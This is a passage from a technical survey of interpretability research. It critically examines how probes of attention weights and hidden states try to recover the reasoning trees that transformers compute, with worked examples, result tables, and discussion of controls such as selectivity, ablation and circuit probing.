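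The untrained control shows that the analysis does not find merges in just any network. But the analysis discards attention that does not fit the merging hypothesis, so it is less able to rule out other methods in a trained network, and the team acknowledges that the networks may use some alongside merging. The merges also often covered less distance than they could have. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could complete searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones.

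This network and Brinkmann and colleagues' network solve closely related problems, but one mostly climbs link by link and the other merges sets. A gold tree with one link per step would fit the first on short paths but misdescribe the second, so a probe fitted to that tree could fail on a network whose method is quite clear from its attention. The method of Kim, He and colleagues avoids this problem by perturbing individual weights, but it is limited to small networks because the number of runs it needs grows with the square of the input's length.

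No one seems to have comparably recovered deep trees from attention in pretrained language models. The studies of such models that Maltoni and Ferrara compare stop at two steps. One of them, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), found specialised attention heads in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but leaves open whether the same organisation persists in longer chains. Other recent work uses attention for different purposes. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the strongest attention from a parent to a child in a tree that is already known, and *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) averages attention over heads to help check written steps. Zhong and colleagues tried to recover deeper ProofWriter graphs from language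 models, but used hidden states instead of attention.

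## Recovering the tree from hidden states

A hidden state combines what every attention head in the earlier layers brought to its position, so a probe does not have to find the few heads that carry a link. It does need a position to read. The closing bracket of a ListOps list is a natural place to look for the list's value, but a deduction problem has no such place for "Fiona is green" if the model must derive that statement itself. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, added the statement to the text and read the hidden states there. Other researchers have waited for the model to write the node, or added only the name of the quantity they were probing for.

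### Reasoning DAG Probing

To get a vector for each node in a proof, Zhong and colleagues run a frozen model once per node. The input is all the facts and rules of a ProofWriter problem, followed by the node's sentence. The vector *z* is the average of the hidden states over that sentence's tokens at one layer.

None of these runs includes the question, so the model processes "Fiona is green" with no indication that the question is whether Fiona is nice. The probes can therefore measure how a statement relates to the facts and rules, but not how the model plans an answer. The researchers assemble the graph only afterwards, by combining the runs.

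One probe predicts what Zhong and colleagues call depth, which they count back from the answer, so it can differ from height. "Level" is a clearer name for this measure, and the answer has the highest level. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector,

level(*v*) = *w* · *z*ᵥ,

and it trains on pairs from the same graph in which *u* is one level above *v*, with the penalty

log(1 + *e*^−(level(*u*) − level(*v*))).

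The penalty is 0.13 when the probe scores *u* higher than *v* by 2, and 2.13 when it scores *u* lower by 2. The probe therefore learns the order of the nodes, but the penalty does not determine how far apart their scores should be.

A distance probe predicts the length of the longest directed path between two nodes and skips pairs with no path. It takes the absolute difference between the two vectors, entry by entry, and forms another weighted sum,

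distance(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *a*ₖ |*z*ᵤₖ − *z*ᵥₖ|,

with weights *a*ₖ that minimise the squared error. The revised version of the paper adds an adjacency probe, also linear, which scores each pair of nodes for whether an edge joins them.

The original version rebuilt the graph from levels and distances alone. It drew an edge between two nodes if their predicted distance and the gap between their predicted levels were both within chosen thresholds, and pointed the edge towards the higher level. The resulting graph never has cycles, but this method could not recover Fiona's proof even with perfect probes. By the longest path, "green" is four steps from "nice" and "cold" is four steps from "red", but only the first pair has an edge in the gold graph, and no threshold can separate the two. With both thresholds at 1, the method finds five of the seven edges and no false ones, for an F1 of 0.83. With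 both at 4, it finds all seven but adds seven false ones, and the F1 falls to 0.67. An adjacency probe avoids this limit because it can learn about edges directly.

### Results on ProofWriter

Zhong and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. They measured the rank correlations for levels and distances, and the share of graphs in which the final conclusion received the highest predicted level. All three scores rose quickly through the early layers, peaked in a broad band around layer 25 and then declined slightly.

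The rebuilt graphs showed the same pattern. Their edge F1 peaked at about 0.5 with the best thresholds. Recall was higher than precision, so the procedure tended to draw too many edges. In one proof, it recovered four of the six gold edges at layer 22.

The decline in the last layers may occur because the information fades or because it takes a form these probes detect poorly. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* somewhat supports the second explanation. It compares probes that measure straight-line distance with probes that use hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes can grow in a branching tree. On PrOntoQA, the straight-line probes got much worse in the final layer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but the hyperbolic ones did not. Qwen2.5, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, showed no such decline. Zhong and colleagues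 saw a late decline in both kinds of model, so the decline they found may have a different cause.

They also report that low levels are easiest to read in earlier layers and high levels in later ones, as if the model built the proof from the bottom up. This evidence is weak because it relies on the level probe's absolute error. That error averaged several levels on a scale from 0 to 5, since the training penalty doesn't depend on the absolute values of the probe's outputs. If the outputs grew from layer to layer, low levels would fit best early and high levels late, even if the model didn't build the proof from the bottom up.

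#### Baselines and model size

Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with three baselines:

- *Node only*: the model reads the node's sentence without the facts and rules.
- *Bag of words*: the probe receives word counts instead of hidden states.
- *Shuffled labels*: the probe trains on randomly permuted levels and distances.

All three did far worse than the main method. For the node-only and shuffled versions, the correlations stayed below about 0.35 at every layer and did not improve in later layers. The wording of a statement therefore reveals little about its place in the proof, and the probes cannot fit arbitrary labels.

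However, none of the baselines combines the full text with an untrained network. Such a baseline would show how much a probe can get from word overlap and the repetition of given facts.

Scores rose with model size across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, most clearly for distances. The base, instruction-tuned and long-reasoning models at 4 billion parameters differed much less from one another than models of different sizes did, which suggests that most of the readable structure comes from pretraining. But larger models generally have hidden states with more dimensions for a linear probe to use, so a baseline for each size would make the comparison fairer.

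### How much the levels give away

The adjacency probe seems to come closest to reading the graph itself. A table in the revised paper groups pairs of nodes in the test set by the gap between their gold levels, to show how many edges one could find without the probe.

| Gap in levels | Pairs | Joined by an edge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
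| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |

A rule that uses only each node's level, and links every pair of nodes one level apart, predicts 6,026 edges. Of these, 5,425 are among the 6,598 edges in the table, which gives a precision of 90 per cent, a recall of 82 per cent and an F1 of 0.86.

The definition of level partly guarantees this result. A node's level depends on its longest path to the answer, and the next node on that path is one level higher, so every node except the answer has at least one edge to the next level. If each level held a single statement, an edge would join every pair of statements on neighbouring levels. The 90 per cent figure therefore also shows that these proofs are narrow, closer to chains with some reuse than to trees with many branches.

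A high overall adjacency score could therefore come from a probe that has learned only the levels. A harder test is to separate the 518 adjacent pairs two levels apart from the 4,298 other pairs with the same gap. Zhong and colleagues score each gap separately, using average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. But they then rescale the scores for each gap so that the worst layer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled curves show which layer is best for each gap, but not how good the probe is at that layer. A gap whose score improved from 0.90 to 0.92 would look much the same as one whose score improved from 0.11 to 0.80.

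### Reading and steering the graph during generation

If the structure matters for reasoning, probes should recover it better when the model succeeds. In the original version, Zhong and colleagues let the model write up to 1,024 tokens on each of 1,896 test problems. It answered 804 correctly and 230 incorrectly, and did not finish the other 862. The probes did better on the correctly answered problems, though the groups overlapped substantially. Harder proofs could explain part of the difference, since they may be harder to probe and also take longer to write out.

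The revised version tracks the graph as the model writes. At fixed token counts up to 8,192, the researchers either append each node's sentence to the text so far or find where the model has already mentioned the node. In runs that ended correctly, the F1 of the rebuilt graph rose as the model wrote. Across versions of Qwen3-4B, this F1 predicted later accuracy, most clearly on ProofWriter and less cleanly on maths and programming problems.

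This rise is hard to interpret because the model writes the proof into the text as it goes. Once it has written "Fiona is green" and then "Fiona is young", the order of the sentences reveals their levels. A run that ends correctly has usually written more of the right steps, so a probe that only tracked where each statement appeared would improve as well. Comparing the original probe with one that receives only these positions would show how much the hidden states add.

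To test whether the structure affects the answer, Zhong and colleagues steered the hidden states towards that structure. At chosen points in the text, they located the tokens where Qwen3-4B had mentioned nodes of the gold graph. They calculated which small change to the states at layer 21 would most reduce the three probes' errors, applied it, and let the model continue from the altered states. With steering, 73 of 363 continuations were correct (20 per cent), compared with 47 (13 per cent) without it.

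The gold graph sets the direction of the push, so the push may give the model information about the solution, such as which statement is the conclusion. The baseline is also a model with no steering, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a random push of the same size might help too, for instance by moving the model off an unproductive line of reasoning. A push towards the graph of a different problem would be an even better control than a random push, because it would use the same probes with the wrong structure.

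### H-Probes and paths through small trees

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, read hidden states at nodes that the model writes itself. Their prompts contain a drawing of a binary tree with shuffled labels, such as this one:

```
        5
      /   \
     0     3
    / \   / \
   6   2 4   1
```

The model has to find the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes continuing to a third. It may reason at length first, but its last line must list the path. For example, the path from 6 to 1 is 6, 0, 5, 3, 1. The researchers save the hidden states at these five numbers.

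They first reduce each state to the ten directions in which the states vary most, its principal components, which capture about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. A matrix *B* then maps the ten numbers to a space of two to five dimensions, so that for any two nodes on the path

‖*B*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)‖ ≈ number of links between *i* and *j* in the tree.

This is close to Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe, except that it does not square the distance. A separate linear probe predicts each node's distance from the root, which Dawes and colleagues call depth. The distance probe uses five dimensions and the depth probe adds one, so together they define a six-dimensional subspace of the hidden states.

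The main dataset has 1,000 problems on trees of depth 1 and 2, half of them with a single start and destination. The table gives results for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one chat model, each at its best layer.

| Model | Paths entirely correct | Squared error, distance between nodes | Correlation, distance from root |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
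| R1-distilled, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The distance probe fitted better for models that solved more problems. Within the 14B reasoning model, it also fitted better on problems with an entirely correct path. Dawes and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the structure to solve the task.

A simpler explanation is that the probe reads only each number's position in the answer. On a shortest path, any two nodes are as many links apart in the tree as they are places apart in the answer. In 6, 0, 5, 3, 1, for example, nodes 0 and 1 are three links apart and three places apart. A probe that read only position would therefore get every distance right on correct answers. It would do worse on incorrect answers, because neighbouring entries in those need not be neighbours in the tree. Position would also not help a probe find the distance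 from the root, which did not become easier to read as the models improved.

The baseline does not rule this out, because Dawes and colleagues shuffle the gold nodes, which breaks the match between the distances and both the tree and the places on the line. Routes that double back would be a better test. For example, going from 6 to 5 and then to 2 gives 6, 0, 5, 0, 2, where 6 and 2 are four places apart on the line but only two links apart in the tree. Dawes and colleagues show selected routes of this kind whose states still reflect the tree, but a score for all such routes would be more convincing.

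#### Removing the subspace

Dawes and colleagues then ablated the six-dimensional subspace at layer 31 of the 14B reasoning model, replacing every hidden state *x* with *x* − *Px*, where *P* is the projection onto the subspace. They did this on problems the model had originally solved and compared the damage with that from four other ablations.

| What they removed | Effect compared with removing the probes' subspace |
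|---|---|
| A random six-dimensional subspace | Served as the weakest control |
| The six main components of all states during reasoning | About the same loss of accuracy, less change in the output scores |
| The six main components of the states at node tokens | More loss of accuracy, more change in the output scores |
| The whole hidden state | Accuracy fell to zero |

The subspace clearly contains something the model needs, but it is less clear that this is the tree. Both probes work within the top ten principal components of the node states, and removing the top six of those did more damage than removing the subspace. Almost any large part of this ten-dimensional space may be important for writing the right node. The random control is drawn from the full hidden state, which has thousands of dimensions, so it is much easier to beat than a random six-dimensional part of the same ten would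 be.

#### Frozen probes on deeper trees

Dawes and colleagues also applied the frozen probes to trees of depth 3 and 4, some with missing branches. This is their only test of a frozen probe on a new kind of problem, since they refitted the probes for maths problems and the HiBench benchmark. The distance probe's predictions still correlated well with the true distances in the middle and late layers, again more strongly on correctly solved problems. Its squared error grew, partly because larger trees have larger distances. The correlation for distance from the root was only about 0.2 to 0.3 on correctly solved problems.

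Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can represent the distance between two nodes locally, while distance from the root requires a stable reference point. But the root probe was weak even on the shallow trees, so its performance couldn't drop much. The contrast also fits the simpler explanation, because places on the line match distances on a shortest path at any depth but don't determine how far a node is from the root. The successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the tree in the same way at different depths.

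### What a model works out before it writes

The series *Physics of Language Models* includes a 2024 study by Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu of the stage before a model writes its solution. Their generator, iGSM, makes problems that resemble school maths, with all arithmetic modulo 23. One asks how many backpacks Central High has:

| Quantity | Computed from | Value | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| School daypacks per dance studio | given | 17 | 0 |
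| Messenger backpacks per film studio | given | 13 | 0 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 | 7 | 1 |
| School daypacks per film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Backpacks per film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 | 16 | 4 |

The sentences come in random order, and two of the six are irrelevant because they concern another school. No sentence defines the total number of backpacks per film studio, so the network needs to have learned from other problems that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks.

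The team trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on such problems, with solutions that contained only the necessary steps. On the harder of two datasets, with the question placed last, the model solved 99.5 per cent of problems with 21 operations, the longest in training, and 84.3 per cent of those with 32. The test problems used solution patterns absent from the training data. On problems of the usual kind, the model's correct solutions almost never included an unnecessary step, so it must distinguish the necessary quantities from the others. The team asked how early this distinction is available.

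#### Asking about one quantity at a time

Their method cuts the text at the point of interest and appends the name of a quantity between two markers. A linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker. The network stays frozen, except that training also makes a small adjustment to the vectors for input tokens, restricted to eight directions. The probes answer six questions:

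| When the probe reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| After the problem, before the question if the question comes last | Whether quantity A depends on quantity B, directly or through others |
| After the question, before the solution | Whether A is necessary for the answer |
| At the start of the solution and after each sentence | Whether the network has already computed A; A's value; whether A can be computed next; whether A is both necessary and ready |

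On the harder dataset, the probe for necessary quantities was right 99.6 per cent of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5 per cent on those with 32. The dependency probe was right about 98 per cent of the time or more, both on pairs with a dependency and on pairs without one, even when A was irrelevant to the question. Splitting the score this way matters because a probe that always answered "no" would get 83 per cent overall. The probes also did far better on the trained network than on one with random weights, except on some of the hardest problems.

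The team concludes that the network plans its solution and works out all the dependencies before anyone asks a question, but the timing is less certain. The appended name passes through all 12 layers, so the network may work out whether A is necessary only when it processes the name. The same applies to the statements that Zhong and colleagues append. A high score shows that the network can produce the information at that point with little help, but not that the information was already stored.

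#### Errors that appear before the solution

The network's mistakes are better evidence of planning. It wrote more unnecessary steps when the team changed which quantity an existing problem asked for. On problems built with 32 operations, the probe for necessary quantities was right 92 per cent of the time overall. But of the 1,566 unnecessary quantities that the network later included in otherwise correct solutions, the probe had marked 76 per cent as necessary before the network began writing.

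If the probe were working out the dependencies itself, there would be no obvious reason for its errors to match the network's so closely. A fall from 92 to 24 per cent suggests that the probe reads information the network later uses, although some quantities may be hard enough to cause errors in both. The result is still a correlation, because the team did not change the hidden states to see whether the unnecessary step disappeared.

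Incorrect solutions showed a similar pattern. In the same dataset, the probe for quantities that are both necessary and ready was right 98.3 per cent of the time overall, but 47.2 per cent of the time on the first wrong quantity in a solution.

#### More layers for longer plans

The team probed every layer of networks with up to 20 layers to see how they identify the necessary quantities. Probes of the early layers detected that quantities close to the question in the dependency graph were necessary, and probes of later layers also detected this for quantities further away, up to eight steps. This resembles how Brinkmann and colleagues' network works from the goal towards the root. Every quantity in this test was necessary, so a probe's accuracy would also rise if it predicted "necessary" more often in later layers. The later detection of more distant quantities is therefore more informative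 than the overall improvement.

Accuracy also depended on the number of layers. With 32 operations, a 4-layer network with hidden states of 1,920 numbers solved 27 per cent of the problems. A 20-layer network with hidden states of 576 numbers, and about half as many parameters, solved 87 per cent. Both networks could write out their arithmetic, so the extra layers probably helped them choose which step to write next.

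### What the three methods read, and when

| | Reasoning DAG Probing | H-Probes | iGSM probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold structure | Proof graph | Tree drawn in the prompt | Dependency graph of quantities |
| Where the probe reads | A statement appended to the text | The nodes in the model's final answer | The name of a quantity appended to the text |
| When | Without the question, or during the written solution | After any written reasoning | Before the solution and between its sentences |
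| What it predicts | Levels, distances and edges | Distances between nodes and from the root | Dependencies, necessity, values and readiness |

H-Probes differs most from the others because the tree in its prompt is not a computation tree. The tree's nodes are places to visit, and the model's steps for finding a path between them might be quite different from the tree, as they were in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. Even a perfect probe score would show only that the model represents its input accurately, not how it found the path.

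The other two methods come closer to the computation, but only Zhong and colleagues' adjacency probe tests for direct edges. The dependency probe for iGSM also counts indirect dependence. In the backpack problem, the answer depends on the number of film studios directly, through 7 × 22, and indirectly, because that number helps determine the 22. The dependency probe would therefore output "yes" even without the direct edge. Levels and longest distances miss the edge from "green" to "nice" for a similar reason. These shortcut edges distinguish a reasoning graph from a simple chain, so a test of whether a probe has recovered the graph should score them separately.

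## What a match with the gold tree shows

Suppose a probe recovers the gold tree. The conclusion that the network computes along that tree depends on four premises:

1. The network answers correctly where shortcuts fail.
2. A probe recovers the gold tree on new examples.
3. The probe neither learned the tree by itself nor read it from the text.
4. The network uses what the probe reads.

All four must hold for the same problems, because a network can use different methods for different problems. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbed the gold chain on short paths but relied partly on a heuristic on long ones. So correct answers on long paths and a good probe score on short paths would not support the conclusion for either length.

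The network must also use the tree's links, not only its values. The answer to `[SM 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` is 5. If we replace the network's inner value of 4 with a 6 from another run and the answer becomes 7, the network uses the inner value. But the digits 4 and 7 may also affect the answer in another way. To test this, we could change the digit 4 to a 1, which should change the answer to 2, and then restore the inner value to 4. If the answer returns to 5, the digit affects the answer only through the inner value, as the tree implies.

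### Correct answers and new examples

A model that answers the test problems correctly isn't using a shortcut that fails on them, but it may be using an exact method that skips steps of the gold tree, such as combining a light switch's inputs in pairs.

An example is new to a probe only if the probe could not have memorised the example's parts. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) probed arithmetic problems such as `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`. They made sure that no equation appeared in both the probe's training and test data.

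A probe's score also depends on whether the score counts single links or whole trees. A probe that gets each link right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, recovers all seven links of a graph like Fiona's only 48 per cent of the time.

### Control tasks and baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "run" draws the adjective tag, every "run" counts as an adjective. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

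selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In a similar control for grammatical links, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
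| Grammatical links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points to the real score and 21.6 to the control score, so most of its extra capacity is used for memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

Selectivity can also distinguish between networks on which a probe is about equally accurate. A linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained network, although its accuracy was 96.6 per cent on the first and 96.3 per cent on the second. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network and on something learned in ELMo. Accuracy alone might have suggested that ELMo's layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

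However, control scores depend on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when labels are random. If a network's states make words easy to identify, they also make the words' tags easier to memorise. Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help (*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, 2020). This measure counts the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy, and they found that it did not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

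For ListOps, a control task could assign each inner list, such as `[MIN 4 7 ]`, a random digit that stays the same throughout the data. This would detect memorising by the probe, as would testing it on lists that were not in its training data. Neither method would detect a probe that computes the minimum from the two digits, because such a probe also succeeds on new lists.

Probes also need a control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning recover the right answer when patched in. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50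 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same shuffle would help with Dawes and colleagues' tree distances, which a probe could infer from positions in the answer.

| Check | What a low score on it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, full text | Cues that survive random mixing, such as bracket counts | Cues that training makes easier to read, such as the difference between facts and rules |
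| Text of the node alone, or word counts | Wording that gives away a node's place | Order, and links to the rest of the text |
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Faults in the scoring, or a score that comes from common labels | Memorising, and computing by the probe |
| One random label per word or list | Memorising | Computing by the probe |
| Labels shuffled within each position | Reading the position | Other cues |

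Zhong and colleagues shuffled labels across all examples, which is a weak check on a probe's power because no probe can predict random labels for new examples, however much it can memorise. A control task is a stricter check because its random labels recur in the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising them.

### Different attention patterns for the same task

A probe of attention can pass all of these checks and still fail to identify how the network works, because attention weights do not determine what a network computes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this with bracket languages in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. A valid string closes every bracket in the right order, so `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. The network reads part of a string and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the last one still open.

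The obvious method uses a stack, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to work this way, attending mostly to the last open bracket. Wen and colleagues asked whether a network needs such a pattern. Let *s*(*x*, *q*) be the attention score that a two-layer transformer's second layer gives to an earlier token *x* when the current token is *q*. Their theorem says that for every matching pair of brackets, and for any two closing brackets *q* and *q*′ that could be the current token,

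*s*(open, *q*) − *s*(close, *q*) = *s*(open, *q*′) − *s*(close, *q*′).

A completed pair has no bearing on what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. If the opening bracket always scores higher than its partner by *c*, it receives *e*ᶜ times the attention weight. The pair cancels if the closing bracket's value vector is −*e*ᶜ times the opening bracket's. Otherwise, each completed pair would leave a residue, and in a long enough string the residues would drown out the information about the last open bracket.

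Many patterns meet this condition. If the network attends evenly to all earlier tokens, every score is the same and both sides are 0. Wen and colleagues proved that a network with even attention can solve the task at any length, and networks they trained with attention fixed this way were over 99 per cent accurate. The structure then cannot be recovered from the attention weights, because it is in the value vectors, which cancel in pairs, and in the feedforward network, which picks out the last open bracket.

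The theorem assumes that nesting has a maximum depth and that the first layer's output depends only on a bracket's type and depth. If every token contributes to the result, the condition is necessary for the best possible predictions at every length. It is sufficient only for a particular construction with a six-layer feedforward network. A second theorem covers nearly optimal networks, in which the effect of a completed pair must shrink in proportion to the length of the training strings. Restricting the first layer does not weaken the negative result, because less restricted networks can have at least as many solutions.

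These theorems show which patterns are possible, so the team also trained networks to see which ones occur. The two-layer networks were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns on one string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the team fixed the first layer in the form the theorem assumes, the difference fell to 0.24 with one choice of encoding. Training can therefore favour one pattern even when many would work. The networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so those with varied patterns had not learned an exact method.

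The result applies to methods that look at attention or at a single weight matrix in isolation. A probe like MechanisticProbe might therefore find no tree in a network that handles the structure correctly. The result does not undermine Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis, which tested what each head contributed to the answer.

An attention pattern that is easy to describe can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy its input, and it learned to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern is irrelevant to copying, because a token's own hidden state can carry its identity to the output without attention.

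### Deleting what the probe reads

One way to test whether a network uses a value is to delete the direction in which the probe found it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the value in place. In every case Jiang checked, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy. In one network, the probe scored 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after refitting.

The simplest explanation is redundancy. Suppose a network stores *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read *y* perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if it was using the first copy, even though *y* is still there, and doesn't change if it was using the second, even though it needs *y*. So the size of the drop doesn't show whether the network needs *y*. The subspace ablation by Dawes and colleagues would need the same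 check with a refitted probe.

Jiang instead removes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. In two pretrained models, relative accuracy fell by 71 and 89 per cent, against less than 3 per cent for the random subspaces. One of them, a Mamba model, lost only 0.02 per cent when Jiang removed a single direction. A value stored in a nonlinear form could still survive the full removal.

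Full removal can also delete information the network needs. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small network to compute *a*² + *b* modulo 113. This task doesn't require *b*², but linear probes read it perfectly because *b* determines *b*². Erasing all linearly readable information about *b*² lowered the network's accuracy because it also damaged the information about *b*.

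### Circuit probing

Lepori and colleagues propose looking for the weights that compute a value instead of the states that contain it. Circuit probing works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and choose one attention or feedforward block.
2. Train a mask that switches some of the block's neurons off, so that the remaining ones give similar outputs for inputs with the same intermediate value and different outputs otherwise. A penalty keeps the number of remaining neurons small.
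3. Classify new outputs by their nearest neighbour, using one labelled example per value.
4. Switch off the neurons that the mask kept, and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Circuit probing scored 54.9 per cent on *b*², which the network does not use. Chance is 50 per cent, because two numbers share each square (3 and 110 both give 9) and the classifier has an example of only one of them. The score on *a*², which the network needs, rose gradually during training and passed 90 per cent before the network began to generalise well. Linear probes could decode *a*² almost from the start, so using them to date the computation would have placed it far too early.

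The method can also tell two valid trees apart. A network can compute *a*² − *b*² by squaring and then subtracting, or as (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) by adding and subtracting and then multiplying. In a one-layer network trained on this task, circuit probing found *a*² and −*b*² but neither *a* + *b* nor *a* − *b*, and linear and nonlinear probes gave the same result. An ordinary probe seems more informative here because *a* + *b* combines two inputs, whereas *b*² only relabels one.

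Ablation is less conclusive, because switching off the supposed circuit for *b*² also destroyed the network's performance, even though that circuit did not compute *b*². A drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence unless the classifier has already succeeded. The classifier did succeed in GPT-2 small, and switching off a circuit in the sixth layer made that model much worse at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, while switching off random sets of neurons of the same size did not. The team found no such circuit for verbs in the larger GPT-2 medium.

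### Copied, mixed or computed

The *b*² problem is more serious in language models, whose hidden states contain traces of many earlier tokens. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) sets out a protocol for telling a computed value from copies of its inputs.

#### Minimal pairs

Shalev Merin first tested probes on a digit that the model only has to copy. The test used ten versions of each word problem, identical except for the last digit of one number. An ordinary probe predicts the digit from the hidden state of a single prompt. A minimal-pair probe first subtracts the average hidden state of the ten versions, which removes everything they share, and then predicts the digit. Merin tested both probes at the last token of the prompt, on kinds of problem that were not in their training data.

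The minimal-pair probe was right 79 to 88 per cent of the time on average in three models, and 92 to 97 per cent in a fourth. Ordinary probes were right 12 to 27 per cent of the time when trained on a few dozen kinds of problem, and at most 52 per cent after 45,000 training questions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. So the digit was present in the state, but changed it too little for an ordinary probe to find it reliably among the differences between problems. The minimal-pair probe needs several versions of each question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt.

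Probes also recovered irrelevant details from the prompt. When the prompt mentioned red benches in a nearby park, a minimal-pair probe recovered the colour at least 99 per cent of the time in one model. A probe that seems to read a computed value may therefore be reading the inputs to that computation instead.

#### The copy ceiling

Shalev Merin trains the same probe on one-hot encodings of the input digits to measure how accurate it can be from the inputs alone. This accuracy is the copy ceiling. Only a score above this ceiling shows that the network has combined the inputs.

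The ceiling depends on the operation, and for MIN it is 100 per cent. Suppose a linear probe scores each possible answer *v* by adding *v* for every input digit that is at least *v* and subtracting 100 for every digit below *v*. For 4 and 7, the answer 3 scores 3 + 3 = 6, the answer 4 scores 4 + 4 = 8, and the answer 5 scores 5 − 100 = −95. The minimum always scores highest. A linear probe for the value of `[MIN 4 7 ]` could therefore be perfect on a network that holds the two digits separately and never compares them. For the last digit of a sum (SM), the ceiling in Shalev Merin's data was 10 per cent, the same as guessing. This makes SM a better operator than MIN for testing probes as well as for blocking shortcuts.

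#### The operation swap

A score above the ceiling can still come from a generic mixture of the inputs that makes many combinations readable at once. Just before one model wrote a sum or difference, a probe could read four random functions of the two digits 99 to 100 per cent of the time. The protocol therefore compares problems that differ only in whether they need *a* + *b* or *a* − *b*. It removes the copies from the hidden states and measures what share of the remaining variance each combination explains. With

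*D*₊ = share of (*a* + *b*) − share of (*a* − *b*), on problems that need the sum,

*D*₋ = share of (*a* − *b*) − share of (*a* + *b*), on problems that need the difference,

the test statistic is *I* = (*D*₊ + *D*₋)/2. A fixed preference for sums or differences cancels out. Both *D*s must be positive, and *I* must be at least 0.30 times *N*, the average share of the combination that each problem needs. Shalev Merin set this bar using 420 simulated data sets that contained mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio among them was 0.19.

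In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, the shares on sum problems were 0.006 for the sum and 0.004 for the difference. On difference problems, they were 0.001 for the sum and 0.008 for the difference. This gives *I* = (0.002 + 0.007)/2 = 0.0045 and *N* = 0.007, a ratio of about 0.64 (0.63 before rounding). The model's state follows the operation, but the effect is under 1 per cent of the remaining variance. The full problem was *a* ± *b* − *c*, so the state could also contain the final answer plus *c*, which equals *a* ± *b*.

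#### The copy-controlled replacement

The last step tests use. If *U* holds the directions that carry the value, and *h* and *h*′ are the states from two problems, the replacement is

*h* + *UU*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*).

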